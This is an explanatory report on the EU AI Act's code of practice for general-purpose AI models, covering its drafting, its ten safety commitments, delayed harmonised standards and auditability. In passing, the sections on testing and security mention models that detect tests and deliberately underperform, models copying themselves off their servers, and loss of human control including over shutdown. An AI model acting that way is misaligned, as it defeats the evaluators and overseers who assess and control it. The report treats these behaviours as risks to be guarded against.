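A tighter deadline would not have solved the problem. Accepting the request and holding the public enquiry can take about 29 of the 52 weeks. If the experts could skip the formal vote, that would have left 23 weeks to write the standards, deal with every comment and obtain the Commission's assessment. This also assumes that the request was ready on the first day, whereas the Commission had needed about eleven months to get from a first draft to a final decision on the request for the high-risk standards.

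The Commission could have started before the Act was law, as it did with the high-risk standards. But even if it had started at the political deal of 9 December 2023, it would have had just under 20 months until the model duties applied. Standards took much longer than any of these schedules allowed. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act came out in October 2026, 41 months after the original request. At that pace, standards on models requested in August 2024 would arrive in January 2028.

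The code was also late, but only by weeks. According to *EU AI Act*, a note by the international law firm Latham & Watkins, the code came out on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board endorsed it on 1 August, the day before the duties began to apply.

However, the calendar explains only part of the choice, because the legislators set it themselves. They gave providers of most high-risk systems two years to prepare and could have given model developers the same. A standard that kept to the 23-month schedule would then have been ready a few weeks before the duties applied, but developers could have released more capable models for another year without any duty to assess systemic risks. Once the negotiators decided this was too long to wait, they needed an instrument that did not depend on the standards bodies.

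### Standards for models: postponed or rejected?

Article 40 of the Act still provides for standards for general-purpose models. Under the Act, providers may rely on a code only until such a standard exists, and the AI Office is to have codes reviewed "in particular in light of emerging standards". *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the code as a bridge between the start of model providers' duties and the eventual adoption of standards.

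Still, the Act sets no date for those standards. Under Article 40(2), the Commission must request standards "without undue delay" for all the high-risk requirements, but for the model duties only "as applicable". The Act does not define this phrase, and the Commission can read it as permission to choose when to make the request. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission decided to test the code first. Parliament and the Council could have set a deadline in the 2026 amendments, but they left the words on models unchanged while ordering new standardisation work for high-risk systems in the same paragraph.

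The Commission's decision to wait before requesting standards is defensible. Standards are supposed to record accepted good practice, and developers and regulators can learn from the code which practices deserve acceptance. But while the Commission waits, providers have no way to obtain a presumption of conformity. The Act sets no date by which they must stop relying on the code, so the temporary solution of 2023 can continue until the Commission requests standards.

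## September 2024 to August 2025: how the code was drafted

The AI Office had nine months to get a code written and almost no legal rules on how to do it. According to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, the office first leaned towards a closed process and opened it after public and political pressure. At the end of July 2024 it invited model developers, other companies, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics to take part. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) required developers to have existing or planned operations in the EU and organisations to be in the EU's register of lobbyists. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

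### Chairs instead of votes

Participants could join any of four working groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern all model providers. The other three dealt with systemic risk: how to identify and assess it, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should manage it internally.

The AI Office appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of these groups, and they wrote the text. It chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests in the matter, and also considered gender and geography. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning, chaired the group on technical measures. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on internal governance. The AI Office provided organisational support and legal advice.

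In each round, the chairs published a draft, discussed it with the working groups online, collected written comments and wrote the next version. Participants commented on the first draft through the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), which had a rating scale from 1 to 5, a 2,000-character field for general remarks and separate questions on each part. Developers also met the chairs in separate workshops, which other participants criticised as privileged access. The AI Office shared minutes of these workshops with all participants, but the minutes were high-level, and the workshops followed the Chatham House rule, which forbids revealing who said what (European Commission, *First workshop with general-purpose AI model providers*).

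The chairs of the code did not need anyone's agreement on the text, whereas a CEN committee must seek consensus, examine every comment and then submit its text to a weighted national vote. The chairs polled the working groups to gauge opinion, but participants never voted on the code. Under the AI Office's call, the final code only had to reflect the submissions "as far as possible while ensuring a convincing implementation of the legal framework".

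This made the process much faster. The chairs published their third draft a little over 23 weeks after the opening meeting, whereas CEN allows 25 weeks to prepare and hold one public enquiry. But participants had no right to an answer. In the second draft, the chairs briefly explained their main changes and warned that an unchanged passage might be one they had not got to yet.

Because the code is voluntary, developers could refuse to sign it, which gave them a power the other participants lacked. The AI Office planned to let them say at the closing meeting whether they intended to use it. The chairs could overrule any developer on any point, but the code would have been of little use if all the large developers had rejected it.

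### Three drafts and a missed date

The table shows how the text changed from version to version. The chairs shortened the list of commitments each time, partly by merging them, so the lower number alone does not mean the code became weaker.

| Version | Published | Written comments due | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 22 measures, with sub-measures |
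| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 21 commitments, with measures and sample performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 18 commitments, with measures |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | 12 commitments, with measures |

The chairs described the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) as "light in detail" and included many open questions in it. They received 354 written submissions and published the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) three weeks after the submission deadline. The second draft drew another 336 submissions. During this time the chairs also presented their work to the AI Board and to the European Parliament's working group on the Act.

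The schedule slipped at the third draft. In December, the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) announced the third draft for the week of 17 February, but it came out about three weeks later. The Commission still expected a final text in May. The chairs missed the legal deadline of 2 May by almost ten weeks, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives no reason for the delay.

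The delay left developers 23 days between the final code and the start of their duties on 2 August, instead of the three months the Act would have given them. It also came in the least open part of the process. The third draft was the last that participants could comment on in writing, and the chairs cut the number of commitments from 18 to 12 after it.

### Key performance indicators

A key performance indicator (KPI) is a figure or simple check that shows whether a company does what it has promised. In its call, the AI Office had asked for KPIs "as appropriate". The chairs left a place for them below the measures and sub-measures in the first draft, but had not yet had time to write them.

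The second draft included example indicators. Every six months, developers would have had to rerun all the evaluations relevant to the highest level of risk and half of those relevant to lower levels. Outside testers would have had to get access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. Other indicators measured only whether a company's documents were complete. For example, a company would have had to define an unacceptable level for every risk it had identified. It could have met this requirement by setting every level so high that no model would reach it, although it would also have had to explain its choice.

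The chairs dropped all indicators from the next version, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and said that nobody should expect them in the final code. They said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, but did not explain why the code could not include both.

The change made the code more dependent on the AI Office's expertise, because an official can compare a figure with a target without knowing much about AI, but has to understand the tests to judge a report on a model's risks. It also made the code less like a harmonised standard, which should contain reproducible tests. The AI Office lost little when many of the sample indicators were dropped, because they counted paperwork. Losing the 30-day limit mattered more, because an outside tester could easily have shown that a company had broken it.

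### The list of systemic risks

Companies must assess every risk on the code's main list, but have more freedom to decide which other risks deserve attention. The first draft named six:

- cyberattacks,
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons,
- loss of control over autonomous models,
- the use of models to automate AI research,
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation,
- large-scale discrimination.

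The chairs asked participants which criteria should be used to decide whether a risk is systemic. In the second draft, the chairs proposed their own criteria, some taken from the Act's definition. These included that the risk should be specific to high-impact capabilities and that model developers should be able to assess it.

The second list had five risks. The chairs moved automated AI research into a broader category, "loss of human oversight", and narrowed the risk of manipulation. In the first draft, manipulation had included loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge, which are hard to attribute to any one model. The new version concentrated on cases such as large-scale election interference. The chairs put privacy violations, infrastructure failures and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse on a separate list, which companies had to consider when looking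 for further risks. They said they wanted a clear core of risks and the flexibility to add others.

The AI Office was not sure that the list of systemic risks belonged in the code. In a note within the second draft, it pointed out that systemic risk is a basic concept of the Act and must mean the same thing for all providers, including those that do not sign the code. It suggested that parts of the list might fit better in its own guidelines, but the list stayed in the code.

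In the third draft the chairs removed discrimination from the main list, which left cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The final code kept these four. The criteria in the second draft suggest that the chairs removed discrimination because a model does not need high-impact capabilities to discriminate on a large scale. A simple recruitment tool can do so if enough employers use it. In December the chairs had already attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", its tendencies to behave in certain ways, rather than to its capabilities.

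Civil society groups objected that the assessment of risks to fundamental rights was becoming optional. Members of Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act said the same in a letter to the Commission in March 2025, and argued that a code should not reinterpret what the legislators had agreed. Both the critics and the chairs could cite the Act's definition of systemic risk, which expressly mentions harm to fundamental rights but also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

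The chairs' reading fits the wording better, but it leaves dealing with discrimination mostly to the firm that sells a recruitment tool, even if the bias comes from the underlying model. Parliament had raised this problem in 2023. Despite the dispute, the co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act endorsed the final text, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code* (2025).

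### Independent external evaluation

Participants disagreed most clearly about whether outsiders should test a model before release. The first draft required developers to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or specialised companies. The chairs asked when such testing would be unnecessary or even counterproductive, and who was qualified to do it.

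Developers replied that there were still few qualified testers and that strict requirements could be needlessly burdensome. They also feared that they could end up needing an outside tester's approval to release a model. Other participants insisted on mandatory testing, and some wanted stricter rules than those in the first draft.

The chairs narrowed the requirement in the second draft. A developer needed outside assessors for a particular risk only if it could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could do the assessment itself and explain why. It could also reject the assessors' recommendations if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

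The chairs said that this matched their reading of the Act's preamble and addressed the fear of a licensing system. Developers did not have to submit the report until they released the model, and they could disagree with the assessors. The chairs also did not require assessors to be based in the EU, so that developers could use the same assessment in several countries.

The third draft reversed the emphasis by requiring developers to obtain independent external assessments before putting a model on the market "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". Industry critics wanted the code to encourage outside assessment rather than require it. They argued that the preamble mentions both internal and external testing and that the science of evaluation was too immature for a mandate. The chairs kept the requirement in the final code, again with exceptions.

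The third draft made outside testing the rule, so a developer that wanted to avoid it needed an exception. This was a smaller change than it looks, because under both the second and third drafts a developer with enough in-house expertise could avoid outside testing only by making a case that its model was safe enough. A committee that had to find consensus would have struggled to settle this, because the sides disagreed on whether to mandate outside testing at all. The chairs could choose a middle position and change it three months later.

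### What else developers objected to

The first draft required developers to send the AI Office the same safety report that they used internally to decide on development or release, which would have given the office an unusually direct view of those decisions. Some respondents called this onerous. They also warned, as the chairs described in the second draft, that legal departments could insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff began it, because every internal report might end up with a regulator.

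The chairs removed the rule and instead asked companies to report the reasoning and information behind their decisions. The warning was plausible, since engineers write more frankly when they do not expect a regulator to read their work. But the AI Office now receives a document written for it and cannot easily tell what the company left out.

The chairs also relaxed the rules on near misses, in which a serious incident almost happens. The first draft required companies to set up processes for reporting them, but the second only encouraged this. Other changes made the code stricter. The second draft required companies to review their safety frameworks at least every six months, instead of once a year.

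Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that big companies could mostly comply with even the most intensive requirements, "but that doesn't mean all is well". The chairs had written the rules on systemic risk assuming that only a few companies would have to follow them, and said that they might need a more graduated system if the number grew.

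### What the adequacy assessment means

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published its opinion that the code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reports. The AI Board assessed the code separately and also found it adequate.

The Board's assessment was more independent than the Commission's, because the Commission's own AI Office had designed the procedure, selected the chairs and advised them on the law. With a harmonised standard, by contrast, the Commission receives the text from a private body it does not control.

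Because of the assessment, companies that sign the code can use it to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. Without the assessment, a developer could have followed the code fully and then learned that the Commission considered it too weak. Companies that do not sign may face closer scrutiny, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

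The assessment does not give signatories a presumption of conformity. The chairs had said in all three drafts that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and that a company remains responsible for systemic risks the code does not mention. The Commission and the Board assessed only the text, not any company's safety framework or tests, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory applied an adequate code badly.

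The Commission's opinion leaves the code open to monitoring and later adaptation, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* notes. But according to the preamble of the third draft, signatories would have to sign any update themselves, so the AI Office cannot simply impose one on them.

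## What the code asks of developers of the most advanced models

Ten of the code's 12 commitments are in the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said they expected the chapter to cover about 5 to 15 companies and gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they meant. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes these rules on models as the most detailed in its sample, but notes that they bind only the companies that sign.

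The other two commitments concern transparency and copyright. Under the transparency chapter, a company fills in a standard form for each model, covering details such as its design, training data and energy use, and keeps the form for at least ten years. The AI Office can request it, and firms that build on the model should normally receive the information they need within 14 days. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the copyright chapter, under which a company adopts a copyright policy and controls its web crawlers, the programs that collect training data. The crawlers must not get around paywalls, must avoid sites that European authorities list as persistent infringers, and must obey robots.txt, a file in which website owners state what crawlers may not collect. The company must also limit the risk that its models reproduce protected works,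 and give rights holders a contact for complaints. These measures only help to show that the company has the policy the Act requires. According to the institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, they do not affect compliance with copyright law itself.

### The framework

A company that follows the Safety and Security chapter starts by writing a safety framework (Commitment 1). This document explains how the company will assess the systemic risks of its models and keep them at an acceptable level. It must include:

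- the points during development at which the company will run quick tests, for example after a certain amount of training,
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards needed at each level of risk,
- an estimate of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level its existing models have reached,
- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model,
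- who in the company is responsible for what, and how the company will update the framework.

The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the unredacted text.

At least once every 12 months after release, the company must review whether the framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it. The review must list any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. The company may have to do a review sooner if there is a serious incident or a major change in how it develops its models.

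### Four compulsory risks

Next, the company identifies the systemic risks of its model (Commitment 2). Every signatory must assess four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** The model could make it much easier to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or could make an attack more harmful.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
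- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding security flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** People could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter gives many examples, including discrimination, loss of privacy and the concentration of power, but the company decides which of these are systemic. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and, as in the drafts, be specific to high-impact capabilities. A company can therefore consider discrimination and then set it aside on the same grounds as the chairs apparently did.

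*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the outcome of the dispute over fundamental rights a compromise. However, it finds almost no reference to those rights in the four risks that developers must assess, apart from a limited one under manipulation.

The company then writes scenarios of how each risk it identifies could cause harm. In a cyber scenario, a criminal group might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software and write a program to exploit it. The company decides how many scenarios it needs and how detailed they should be.

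### Testing the model

To analyse each risk (Commitment 3), the company collects general information, such as records of past incidents and interviews with experts, and tests the model. It traces how the model could lead to harm and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

The rules on model evaluations, or tests, are more demanding. Evaluations must be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Suppose a company measures how often its model can break into a simulated computer network. The test is internally valid if the result is accurate for that simulation, which requires enough attempts and a model that did not see the solutions in training. It is externally valid if the result also indicates what the model could do in a real network. If nobody defends the simulated network, a high score may overstate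 the danger. The test is reproducible if another team with the same materials gets consistent results.

Testers must also try to bring out everything the model can do, because a model that fails with a simple instruction may succeed with better tools or more computing time. They must at least match the skills of the attackers in the scenario and the tools that customers are likely to use, and minimise the risk that the model detects a test and deliberately performs badly. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) interprets these rules as requiring evaluations that target a specific systemic risk and its scenarios, in which case a good result on a general safety benchmark would not be enough.

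The company must give its testers adequate time, computing power and access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most evaluations, the chapter's example of an appropriate period is at least 20 business days. If the company's case for release depends on the model's safeguards, the testers must also try to get past them.

With two exceptions, the company must have qualified outside evaluators, as well as its own staff, test the model for each systemic risk. The outside evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company.

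The company does not need outside evaluators for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous. Most flagship models will fail this test, because companies usually release them for their higher scores. The exception is more useful for smaller and cheaper models. One weakness is that any model released before the code can serve as the reference model, even if it never went through the chapter's assessment. The company only has to know that model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

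The other exception applies if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its report to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluator.

Testing must continue after release. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The company must also do its own monitoring, for example by collecting user feedback and following online forums. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro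 zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade press article, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that this monitoring can include analysing how people use a model.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The company compares the results with its own risk tiers (Commitment 4). A tier is a level of risk that a model reaches when it has certain capabilities. For example, a company could define a cyber tier as the ability to break into a typical company network without human help. The chapter requires tiers to be measurable and to refer to capabilities, although a company may add other measures. At least one tier must lie above what the model can currently do. For risks other than the four compulsory ones, a company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

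The company sets the tiers, and it must explain why staying within them keeps the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities, models can improve after the assessment, and attackers may get around safeguards. The chapter does not prescribe thresholds or the size of the margin. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major AI regulatory framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or specified how to verify compliance with such a threshold.

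If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it must not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. It may have to restrict access or withdraw a model that is already on sale. The company makes this decision without needing the AI Office's approval.

Some companies might want to judge a model only by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of models already available. If each company did this, overall risk could rise step by step without any single release appearing to matter. According to the German article, the AI Office will accept clauses allowing this only in exceptional circumstances and with strict conditions on evidence and procedure.

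### Safeguards and security

Under Commitment 5, a company's safety measures must be appropriate, and robust enough to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. The chapter suggests, but does not require, filtering dangerous material out of the training data, blocking certain requests, training the model to refuse them, or giving access to vetted users first. The company must also consider how it distributes the model. For instance, a filter on its own servers has no effect once users can download the model and run it themselves.

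The rules on protecting the model from theft (Commitment 6) are much more specific. Each company sets a security goal naming the attackers it intends to keep out, who must include insiders and non-state outside attackers. The chapter describes the outside attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A company must plan for government hackers only if it expects them to attack.

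An appendix lists the security measures, which include multi-factor authentication, a register of every device that stores the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), strong encryption, and a check of access rights at least every six months. The listed insider threats include AI models themselves, and companies must isolate their models so that the models cannot copy themselves to other computers. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. These rules do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

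### The model report

Before release, the company collects its results in a model report for the AI Office (Commitment 7). The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, what conditions would invalidate that explanation, and how the company decided to proceed. It must also describe the safeguards and their limits, and how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. For every relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs. Officials can use these samples to check whether the company's interpretation of a score is plausible.

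The company must give the AI Office the report by the time it releases the model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must submit an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable and describe any major changes in the risks that the AI Office should know about.

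The company must update the report when something seriously undermines the report's reasoning, such as an incident or new test methods that reveal more of the model's abilities. If the cause is a change the company makes to the model, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. It must also send an update on each of its most capable models at least every six months. A model is exempt from this if its capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if it is similarly safe or safer for every risk.

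### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires the company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing how it manages systemic risk, managing the risks day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is adequate. The company must also provide appropriate resources and promote a "healthy risk culture", in which staff can, for example, challenge decisions without fear of retaliation.

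The chapter describes an arrangement that normally satisfies the rule on responsibilities. In it, a committee of the board oversees risk, and the executives in charge of research or products manage it. An executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors their work, and an internal audit function checks the whole system. A company may choose a different arrangement, but the text is less clear about which alternatives would satisfy the rule.

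The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret Commitment 8 and what companies should do first. It concentrates on the rule on responsibilities as the part that most needs clarification. It applies the usual methods for interpreting EU law, which are based on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related laws, and the purpose of the rule. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have a practical effect.

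To see how these methods work, suppose a large company's head of research also monitors the company's risks. The ordinary meaning of the words might permit this, because the basic rule only requires clear responsibilities that suit the company's structure. The surrounding text suggests otherwise, because it recommends that large companies separate monitoring from research, while smaller ones need only give the task to somebody in management. The purpose of the rule also counts against the company, since its head of research would be monitoring risks that come from her own work. The company's case is weak, but a lawyer could still defend it.

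The study also compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist for the rule on responsibilities. The checklist is a recommendation and does not change the text companies signed, but it can make compliance with a loosely worded rule easier to check without new negotiations. The study appeared more than 15 months after the code and covers one of ten commitments.

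### Incidents and records

If a model contributes to a serious incident, even indirectly, the company must report it to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities (Commitment 9). The deadline depends on the harm.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
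| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines are counted in calendar days from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only considers this reasonably likely. It must also search for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, because it would otherwise rarely learn of any.

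The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved and what the company is doing in response. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report analysing the causes is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The company keeps the records for at least five years.

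The last commitment (Commitment 10) also requires a company to keep detailed descriptions of the model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. The AI Office can request these descriptions. The company must also be able to document its key decisions. It must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information.

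### An example: a model close to a cyber tier

Suppose a company plans to release its first model with systemic risk on Monday 6 September 2027. The company and its test results are invented, but the deadlines are those of the chapter. Its framework has three tiers for cyber risk:

- **Tier 1:** the model helps a skilled attacker work faster.
- **Tier 2:** the model breaks into a simulated company network without human help in at least 50% of attempts.
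- **Tier 3:** it does the same in a network with active defenders.

The company chooses a safety margin of ten percentage points, so it treats any model that scores 40% or more as Tier 2. A quick test in June gives 22%. In the full evaluations in July and August, the company's team gets 37%, and the outside evaluators, who give the model better tools, get 44%.

The margin moves the model from Tier 1 to Tier 2, so the company must put the Tier 2 safeguards in place. Under its framework, these are a filter for requests related to attacks and a rule that only vetted customers can use the strongest cyber functions. Both teams then try to get past these safeguards and rarely succeed, so the company decides that the risk is acceptable. The chapter requires the framework to include a tier that the model has not reached, and Tier 3 meets this requirement.

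| Date | Event | What the authorities receive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2027 | The company expects training to pass 10^25 operations | Notification to the Commission |
| 28 May | The company approves its framework, three days before the deadline | Access to the framework by 4 June |
| 7 June to 2 July | It advertises for outside evaluators | Nothing |
| July and August | It tests the model, adds safeguards and assesses the risk again | Nothing |
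| 6 September | Release | The model report, or an interim report now and the full one by 27 September |
| 15 November | The company learns that criminals used the model to steal a retailer's customer data | First incident report by 20 November |
| 19 November | It sends the first incident report | An update by 17 December |
| 10 January 2028 | It resolves the incident | Final incident report by 10 March |
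| 6 March | Six months have passed since release | Updated model report, unless an exception applies |

The incident may also invalidate the company's reasons for accepting the risk. If the criminals got past the filter with a simple trick, the company must revise its model report within a reasonable time, without waiting until March. If they had instead caused irreversible damage to a power grid, the first incident report would have been due within two days, on 17 November. The two-day deadline may not apply to serious disruption that engineers can reverse.

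Under these rules, the AI Office may not see the score of 44% until the day customers get the model, or up to three weeks later if the interim report leaves it out. The office could have seen and questioned the 50% threshold in early June, but it would not have known how close the model was to it. Another company could have set Tier 2 at 80% and released the same model without the extra safeguards. That company would have had to justify the higher threshold, but the chapter contains no figure that would show the threshold was too high.

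### What an auditor could check

The European Commission describes the chapter as "concrete state-of-the-art practices". This is true of the deadlines and most of the security measures, but much less true of the decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release. The table separates the more concrete parts of each commitment from the less concrete ones.

| Commitment | Precise enough to audit | Depends on judgement |
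|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Contents, approval date, yearly review | Whether the framework is "state-of-the-art" |
| 2. Risk identification | Assessment of the four compulsory risks | Which other risks are systemic; "appropriate" scenarios |
| 3. Risk analysis | Use of outside evaluators, or a documented exception | Whether evaluations are "at least state-of-the-art" |
| 4. Acceptance | A measurable tier that the model has not reached | The level of the tiers; an "appropriate" safety margin |
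| 5. Safety measures | Whether the company has described them and their limits | Whether they are "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" |
| 6. Security measures | Encryption, device register, access checks | Whether a substitute measure achieves the same objective |
| 7. Model report | Delivery date, samples, six-monthly updates | Whether the reasons for release are convincing |
| 8. Responsibility | Who has which role | "Appropriate" resources; a "healthy risk culture" |
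| 9. Incidents | Dates and contents of reports | When a suspicion is reasonably likely |
| 10. Documentation | Whether the records exist | Whether publication is "necessary" |

The chapter's glossary defines the vague terms only in general language. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. "Best practice" is the method that developers of such models accept as best at a given time, and "state of the art" is the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice. The chapter's preamble adds that appropriate measures will often need to be at least state of the art. An auditor therefore needs to know what the leading companies and researchers are doing now, and much of that work is not public.

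Outside experts have criticised this freedom. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that companies have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks. Because their methods, baselines and formats differ, the AI Office struggles to compare the results. The report also finds that evaluations have covered trusted access programmes, in which selected customers get access on special terms, less consistently. This matters for cases like the example above, where the company relies on vetting the customers who can use the most dangerous functions.

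Researchers can create their own scale to compare companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores frameworks from 0 to 100% on criteria similar to some of the code's. But the scores depend on weights that reflect the researchers' own view of what matters, and a company that scores poorly can object that it never agreed to those weights.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that companies also make value judgements that look like technical details. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous capabilities, the model sometimes refused to help. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious because it is more likely to overstate the danger than to miss it, but a company that counted refusals as failures would report a lower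 score for an identical model. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where companies make such choices and to require an explanation at each one.

### Would fixed tests be better?

The chairs left the wording open because AI is developing rapidly. For the same reason, the preamble tells readers to interpret the commitments according to their purpose, so that the chapter remains effective. If the chairs had written a particular cyber test into the code in July 2025, companies could have trained their models to behave well on it, or new models could have become so capable that the test no longer distinguished between them. A company that passed would have complied even if better tests showed a serious danger. A "state of the art" requirement becomes stricter as methods improve. The preamble also encourages companies to find more efficient methods with equal or better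 results, which a fixed list would discourage. Even Martino Lena, who criticises how much the code leaves to companies, thinks it is overly optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards.

This is a good argument against fixing the content of tests, but it does not justify all of the vagueness. A common format for reporting results, a rule on how to count refusals and a duty to state the safety margin as a number would not become outdated when models improve. GovAI recommends that companies use a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological threats, and that they link each capability threshold to a named response. The framework currently needs to include only a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier. Under these proposals, companies could still choose their own tests and tiers, but the AI Office could compare them more easily.

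The chairs expected the text to change. They recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office in between. With such a schedule, the code could include some fixed tests that could be replaced when they became too easy. But two years is a long time for a cyber test. The chairs' examples of the most advanced models in July 2025 included o3, and by November 2026 Martino Lena was writing about GPT-6 Astra.

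## 2025 and 2026: missed deadlines, a postponed law and the first harmonised standard

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline for the high-risk standards in the spring of 2025, while the chairs were still revising the code of practice. In September 2024 they had told the Commission about significant delays, and by that December, according to ETUC, the Commission was drafting an amended request.

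### Five delivery dates

The table lists the dates that the Commission or the standards bodies gave for the standards, and what came of them.

| Promised for | Who gave the date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The Commission, in its request of May 2023 | Missed, with no requested draft yet at public enquiry |
| 31 August 2025 | The Commission, in its replacement request of June 2025 | Missed, again with no requested draft at public enquiry |
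| 2026 | CEN-CENELEC, in April 2025 | One standard out by 21 October 2026 |
| Third or fourth quarter of 2026, for the first standards | The JTC 21 secretariat, in September 2025 | Met by one standard, EN 18286 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, in October 2025 | EN 18286 out in October, the others still in development on 21 October |

The second deadline was already impossible to meet when the European Commission set it. The Commission adopted the replacement request, C(2025)3871 or M/613, on 23 June 2025 and asked for all the standards by 31 August, ten weeks later. The ballot in a public enquiry alone normally takes twelve weeks. CEN and CENELEC also had two months to update their work programme, so the updated programme was due only about a week before the finished standards.

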